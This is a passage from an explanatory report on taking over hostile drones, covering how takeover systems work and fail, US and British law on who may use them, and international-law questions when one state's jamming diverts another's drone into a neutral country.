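Remote-controlled weapons can also fail together. When Starshield began cutting off Ukraine's faster drones, it affected many units on the same night, regardless of their pilots' skill. But the operators knew at once that they had lost contact. A group of deceived weapons flying without links would keep attacking, and the first one to fail couldn't transmit a warning about the rest. Scharre's argument is therefore strongest against large groups of identical weapons that fly in radio silence, which is also the design that best resists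 jamming.

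## When may a defender take over a drone, and who answers for where it goes?

Police who spot an unknown drone over a full stadium can shoot it down, but it will fall on the crowd. They can jam it, but it will do whatever its owner set it to do when it loses its control link, and the jammer may also cut off nearby radios and phones. Or they can try to take it over, land it in an empty car park and examine it for evidence.

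Taking over a drone gives the police the most control over where it goes, and so the most responsibility for it. Most other people would be committing a crime if they did this. Responsibility is harder to assign in war, because a state that pushes an enemy's drone off course may send it into a country that isn't fighting.

### Landing someone else's drone

A takeover system detects a drone's radio signals, identifies its protocol and sends commands that override the pilot's. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes systems that land the drone in a zone chosen beforehand. Because the commands are meant for one drone, they should disturb other aircraft less than the false satellite signals that Noh and colleagues used to lead drones away.

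Most public claims about these systems come from companies that sell them or sell an alternative. INTERPOL (2022) reports a rare independent exercise, which it ran with the Norwegian police at Oslo's Gardermoen airport in September 2021 while flights continued. The 17 counter-drone systems tested were more likely to detect drones from the most popular makers, because systems that detect radio signals rely on a library of known models. This limit probably affects takeover more than detection, because a takeover system has to imitate a drone's protocol as well as recognise it.

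The conditions in Oslo also favoured the equipment, because the drones were unmodified shop-bought models and the suppliers' own trained staff operated the systems. Many suppliers needed more than the nine hours they had to set up, which matters to a police force that moves its equipment between events.

Some devices sold or described as hijackers only cut the control link, without giving the defender control of the drone. Thiessen (2022), in *Redesigning the Counter Unmanned Systems Architecture*, tested one such device, the Detachable Drone Hijacker, at the US Naval Postgraduate School in a mock attack on a hydroelectric plant. The target stopped 80 metres short of its destination, hovered, flew back and landed. That would have protected the plant, but a drone set to continue its mission after losing its link might have flown on.

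DroneShield's *What is the Best Drone Defeat Technique?* says that takeover systems fail against drones that use an unknown protocol or an encrypted control link. An update from a drone's manufacturer can also stop a takeover system from working until the system's engineers work out the new protocol. DroneShield sells competing equipment, but these limits follow from how control links work. A drone that properly authenticates its commands will reject takeover commands from police as well as thieves, so better security for delivery drones also makes intruding drones harder to stop.

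D-Fend Solutions, which sells takeover systems, warns in *The Downlink-Only Challenge in Counter-Drone Operations* that a test can mislead if the system has encountered the test drone before. The system may be using stored data from that encounter, which makes it seem able to take over a drone without receiving signals from the pilot's controller. A fair test needs a drone that the system has never encountered.

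Fibre-optic drones and drones that fly without a control link cannot be taken over by radio. MacKenzie and Kanellos (2021), in *Cyberspace Operations*, say that capturing an autonomous drone through its software would require planting malware before the flight. An intelligence service might manage that, but police at a stadium couldn't. Takeover is therefore least useful against a well-prepared attacker and most useful against people who have flown an ordinary drone into the wrong place. INTERPOL says such people cause most incursions.

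### Who may do it in the United States?

An American who takes over a stranger's drone could break several federal laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that intercepting the drone's signals may breach the wiretap laws, and getting into its communications may breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. US law also treats a drone as an aircraft, so the laws against seizing or destroying aircraft may apply. Section 333 of the Communications Act bans deliberate interference with authorised radio communications, including jamming and probably most takeovers.

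Congress has exempted some agencies. Since 2018 the Justice and Homeland Security departments have had powers to counter drones, now set out in the U.S. Code section *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. They may intercept a drone's control signals, disrupt them, "seize or exercise control" of the drone, or destroy it with reasonable force. A separate section exempts the Pentagon from the aircraft piracy law and every provision of the main federal criminal code.

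The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. It doesn't extend them to private companies, so an airport operator still has to call an authorised police force or federal agency.

An interim federal rule took effect on 1 July 2026 and divides the new powers into two tiers. Officers can qualify online to detect drones and warn their operators. To jam, take over or destroy one, they need a two-week residential course at the FBI's training centre in Alabama, with a shorter version for those who work only in prisons. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the other main conditions for takeover:

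- The agency files notice 30 days before an operation, and a signed plan seven days before.
- It uses only approved technology.
- It tells air traffic control within five minutes of switching the system on, or as soon as practically possible.
- It reports what happened within 48 hours.

Knowingly skipping the required notices or reports can cost up to $100,000 per violation. An officer with only the online certificate may not take over a drone, even in an emergency.

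These conditions are easier to meet at a planned event, such as a football final, than when a drone appears unexpectedly. Prisons and critical infrastructure sites can get a standing plan for up to a year, but few agencies have anyone qualified to carry one out. The FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July, in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies. Training places were still scarce in December, according to *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026).

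### The law that Congress left out

The SAFER SKIES Act lists the laws it exempts local police from, and section 333 isn't among them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, tried to close this gap on 2 July. Its wireless bureau ruled in *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (2026) that section 333's ban applies to any "person", a term that includes state and local police but not the federal government. It then gave those police "derivative immunity", so they share the federal government's protection when they act under the SAFER SKIES Act.

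In August, CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC to reconsider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), it argues that a regulator can't grant an exemption that Congress left out. It also argues that derivative immunity protects only agents of the federal government, whereas the interim rule describes local police as acting independently.

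The Act supports the bureau's interpretation because it expressly lets trained police interfere with the radio communications used to control a drone. If section 333 still applied in full, Congress would have authorised that interference and left it illegal. The bureau has probably reached the result Congress wanted, but CTIA's point about agency is serious, and a court might reach the same result by different reasoning. For now, officers are relying on the bureau's interpretation, without a court ruling or an express exemption.

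They also rely on temporary permission to transmit, which the FCC granted on 2 July for 180 days. It expires at the end of December 2026 unless the FCC extends it. CTIA wants the FCC to require police to warn affected networks before jamming, and to start with a monitored pilot programme. Its concern is reasonable, since a jammer protecting a stadium could also block emergency calls from inside it.

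It is even less clear whether the Act allows spoofing. The power to interfere covers communications "used to control" the drone, and a satellite navigation signal that everyone nearby shares may not qualify. But the separate power to seize control doesn't specify a method, and the Act sets aside the law against interfering with satellites.

The latest federal steps have done more for detection than for takeover. In late November the Justice Department concluded that most ways of detecting drones, including radar, cameras and radio sensors, don't breach the surveillance laws, but it didn't approve any new way of stopping drones. Earlier that month the government set up a joint process for evaluating equipment that can disable or take control of drones without endangering other aircraft, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). The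 federal departments' counter-drone powers expire on 30 September 2031, and those of local agencies expire three months later.

### The British approach

Britain avoids the American gap because its exemption explicitly covers radio interference. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes deliberate interference an offence, but the Police Act 1997 makes interference with property or radio signals lawful if a senior officer has authorised it as necessary and proportionate. This power was originally for serious crime, and a 2021 Act extended it to certain offences involving drones.

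A British officer with a valid authorisation therefore doesn't need to rely on a regulator's theory of immunity. The American system specifies training and equipment in much more detail, while the British one depends more on the authorising officer's judgement. In both countries, a private company that took over a drone on its own initiative would generally be breaking the law.

### When one state diverts another's weapon

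Ukraine launched the drone that hit a Latvian oil depot in May 2026, but didn't aim it at Latvia. Russian interference probably diverted it, though Russia may not have meant to send it there either.

Lawyers start by asking whether the act was the state's own and whether it broke a duty owed to another state. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* finds the first question easy, because Russia's armed forces almost certainly ran the transmitters. The second depends on which duty is at issue, and for some duties on what Russia intended. Its conclusions are roughly these:

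| Question | If Russia meant to divert the drones there | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Did it violate the states' sovereignty? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it violate their neutrality? | Yes | Yes, because the risk was foreseeable, though this is a close case |
| Did it use force against them? | Yes, at least where there was damage | Probably not, unless it knowingly disregarded the risk |
| Did it start an armed conflict with them? | Yes, if it sought to cause harm and did | Probably not |

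Russia's best argument is that it was defending itself against incoming weapons by a method the law of war allows. States haven't generally treated stray missiles or navigation errors as a use of force against the country where they land. The UN Charter prohibits force "against" another state, which suggests that some purpose is needed. But the law is unclear, according to a separate Just Security analysis of intent and the use of force.

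The case against Russia gets stronger with each incident. Diverted drones had already crossed into the Baltic states in March, so by May Russia should have known that its transmitters could send drones across the border. If it kept using them without warnings or precautions, a court could reasonably treat that as conscious disregard of the risk, even without proof that anyone in Moscow chose the oil depot as a target.

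Onboard AI complicates the question of intent. Some commentators suggest that jamming cut off the drone's guidance and its own software then mistook the Latvian depot for a similar Russian one. Russia would still have violated Latvia's sovereignty if its interference contributed materially to the drone's crossing into Latvia, but it would be much harder to show that Russia had used force against Latvia.

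Even a deliberate strike of this size would probably fall short of an "armed attack", which gives a state the right to use force in self-defence. The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, though the United States applies it to any use of force. Latvia may still shoot down drones that enter its airspace. It may also demand reparations and respond with otherwise unlawful measures that don't involve force.

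### Does the launching state answer too?

Just Security treats the drones' Ukrainian origin as irrelevant to Russia's responsibility. But Ukraine's launch also helped cause the crossing, so if a state can violate sovereignty without intending to, the same rule could make Ukraine responsible.

Ukraine could plead force majeure, the defence that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance impossible. This defence would be strong for a first diversion, but weaker if Ukraine knew that its drones often strayed on that route. Just Security notes, in discussing Russian drones over Poland, that force majeure doesn't cover situations caused by a state's own neglect. Using better navigation or a route farther from the border would strengthen Ukraine's case and make Latvia safer.

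The same reasoning applies to Ukraine, whose own spoofing diverts Russian drones and could send one into a neighbouring country. Just Security argues that Russia can't rely on necessity or self-defence, largely because it started the war. Ukraine would therefore have a better claim to those defences, but self-defence against Russia wouldn't obviously excuse damage in Romania.

Outside the Baltic, a sea drone was involved in an incident at Constanța, Romania. Ukraine confirmed that the drone was its own and blamed Russian jamming for its course. JURIST's *Romania dispatch* (2026) concludes that the law of armed conflict has not settled who is responsible when one side's interference sends the other's weapon into a neutral state. No international court appears to have ruled on the question.

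### Is redirecting a weapon an attack?

The two sides in a war also owe duties to civilians in each other's territory. The strictest apply to an "attack", which the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), Maxime Nijs of Ghent University considers a case in which a state jams drones aimed at its military headquarters and one veers into an apartment building, killing civilians.

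The legal scholar William Boothby would say that the jamming wasn't an attack, because the defender deflected someone else's violence without choosing a new target for it. This view is appealing because the attacker launched the explosives and the defender may have only seconds to act. It would be odd to judge the defender by the same rules as the attacker.

Nijs thinks that foreseeable physical harm is enough to make jamming an attack, even if the defender doesn't control where the drone comes down. A defender who jams drones expects at least some of them to crash, and knows that a crash in a city can kill people. Shooting the drone down would count as an attack, and jamming it puts the people below in much the same danger. Nijs has the better argument, because Boothby's view would let a defender avoid the rules on protecting civilians by choosing a jammer over a gun.

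Jamming can be lawful even if it counts as an attack. It is aimed at the drones, which are legitimate targets, so the defender hasn't targeted the apartment building. But the expected harm to civilians mustn't be excessive compared with the military advantage of stopping the drones. If the drones may have another way to navigate, that advantage is less certain and justifies less harm. The defender also has to use a safer method if one is available and practical. In some places missiles or guns would be safer, but a country that is short of missiles may not have that choice.

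Boothby and Nijs would no longer disagree if the defender took over the drone and picked its destination. Both would treat that as an attack on whatever the defender selected, so steering a captured drone into a school would be as unlawful as firing a missile at it. Greater control also lets the defender choose an empty field, and a defender who could have done so would find it hard to justify letting the drone fall on a town.

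### Precautions before launch

Whether a drone strike is lawful depends on what the launching side knew and intended beforehand. A strike aimed at a military headquarters therefore doesn't become an unlawful attack on civilians just because jamming sent the drone elsewhere. If the launching side knows the enemy can jam its drones, it has to expect less military advantage from the strike, and so may lawfully accept less harm to civilians around the target.

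Nijs doesn't think the launching side also has to count the civilians whom diverted drones may hit, because the jamming is the defender's own attack. By analogy, the launching side wouldn't have to count people killed by debris from drones the defender shot down. But this reasoning depends on jamming being an attack. If Boothby is right that it isn't, the launch is the only attack, and the case for counting foreseeable deaths from diversion against the launching side is stronger, because otherwise neither side would have to weigh them.

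On either view, the launching side should make its weapons resistant to known interference where it can. Nijs derives this from the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and gives a second navigation system as an example. A state that knew about the jamming and ignored a practical fix might be launching indiscriminate attacks. This rule would be hard on armies that build cheap drones by the thousand, since a decision to save a few dollars on navigation could be used as evidence against them.

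### Rules for the radio spectrum

Russia's neighbours can also object to the transmissions themselves, even if no drone goes astray. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, requires members to avoid harmful interference with one another's radio services. The ITU's Radio Regulations also ban false or misleading signals, a description that fits spoofing well.

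However, the same constitution leaves states free to run their military radio installations, and they must follow the interference rules only "so far as possible". Russia could argue that it can't protect a port under attack without affecting its neighbours. The neighbours could answer that "so far as possible" still requires Russia to limit the power, direction and duration of its transmissions. Lawyers debate whether telecommunications law continues to apply between countries at war, but this gives Russia little help against the Baltic states, which aren't at war with it.

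In 2024 the Radio Regulations Board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) asked Russia to stop interference with European countries' communications satellites. The interference appeared to come from sites including Moscow and Kaliningrad. In March 2025 the ITU, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization jointly expressed grave concern about jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation. That October, ICAO's Assembly condemned Russia and North Korea for such interference.

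These decisions put diplomatic pressure on Russia, but they don't establish who should pay for a diverted drone. Neither agency can force a state to switch off a transmitter. ICAO's Council can rule on disputes under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, and states can appeal its rulings to the International Court of Justice. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case to the Council over the shooting down of flight MH17, and it found against Russia in May 2025.

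Nobody appears to have brought such a case over a diverted drone. The Convention mostly excludes military aircraft, which would give Russia an immediate objection. But it also bans flying pilotless aircraft over another country without permission, and a claim based on that ban might have to name Ukraine as well.
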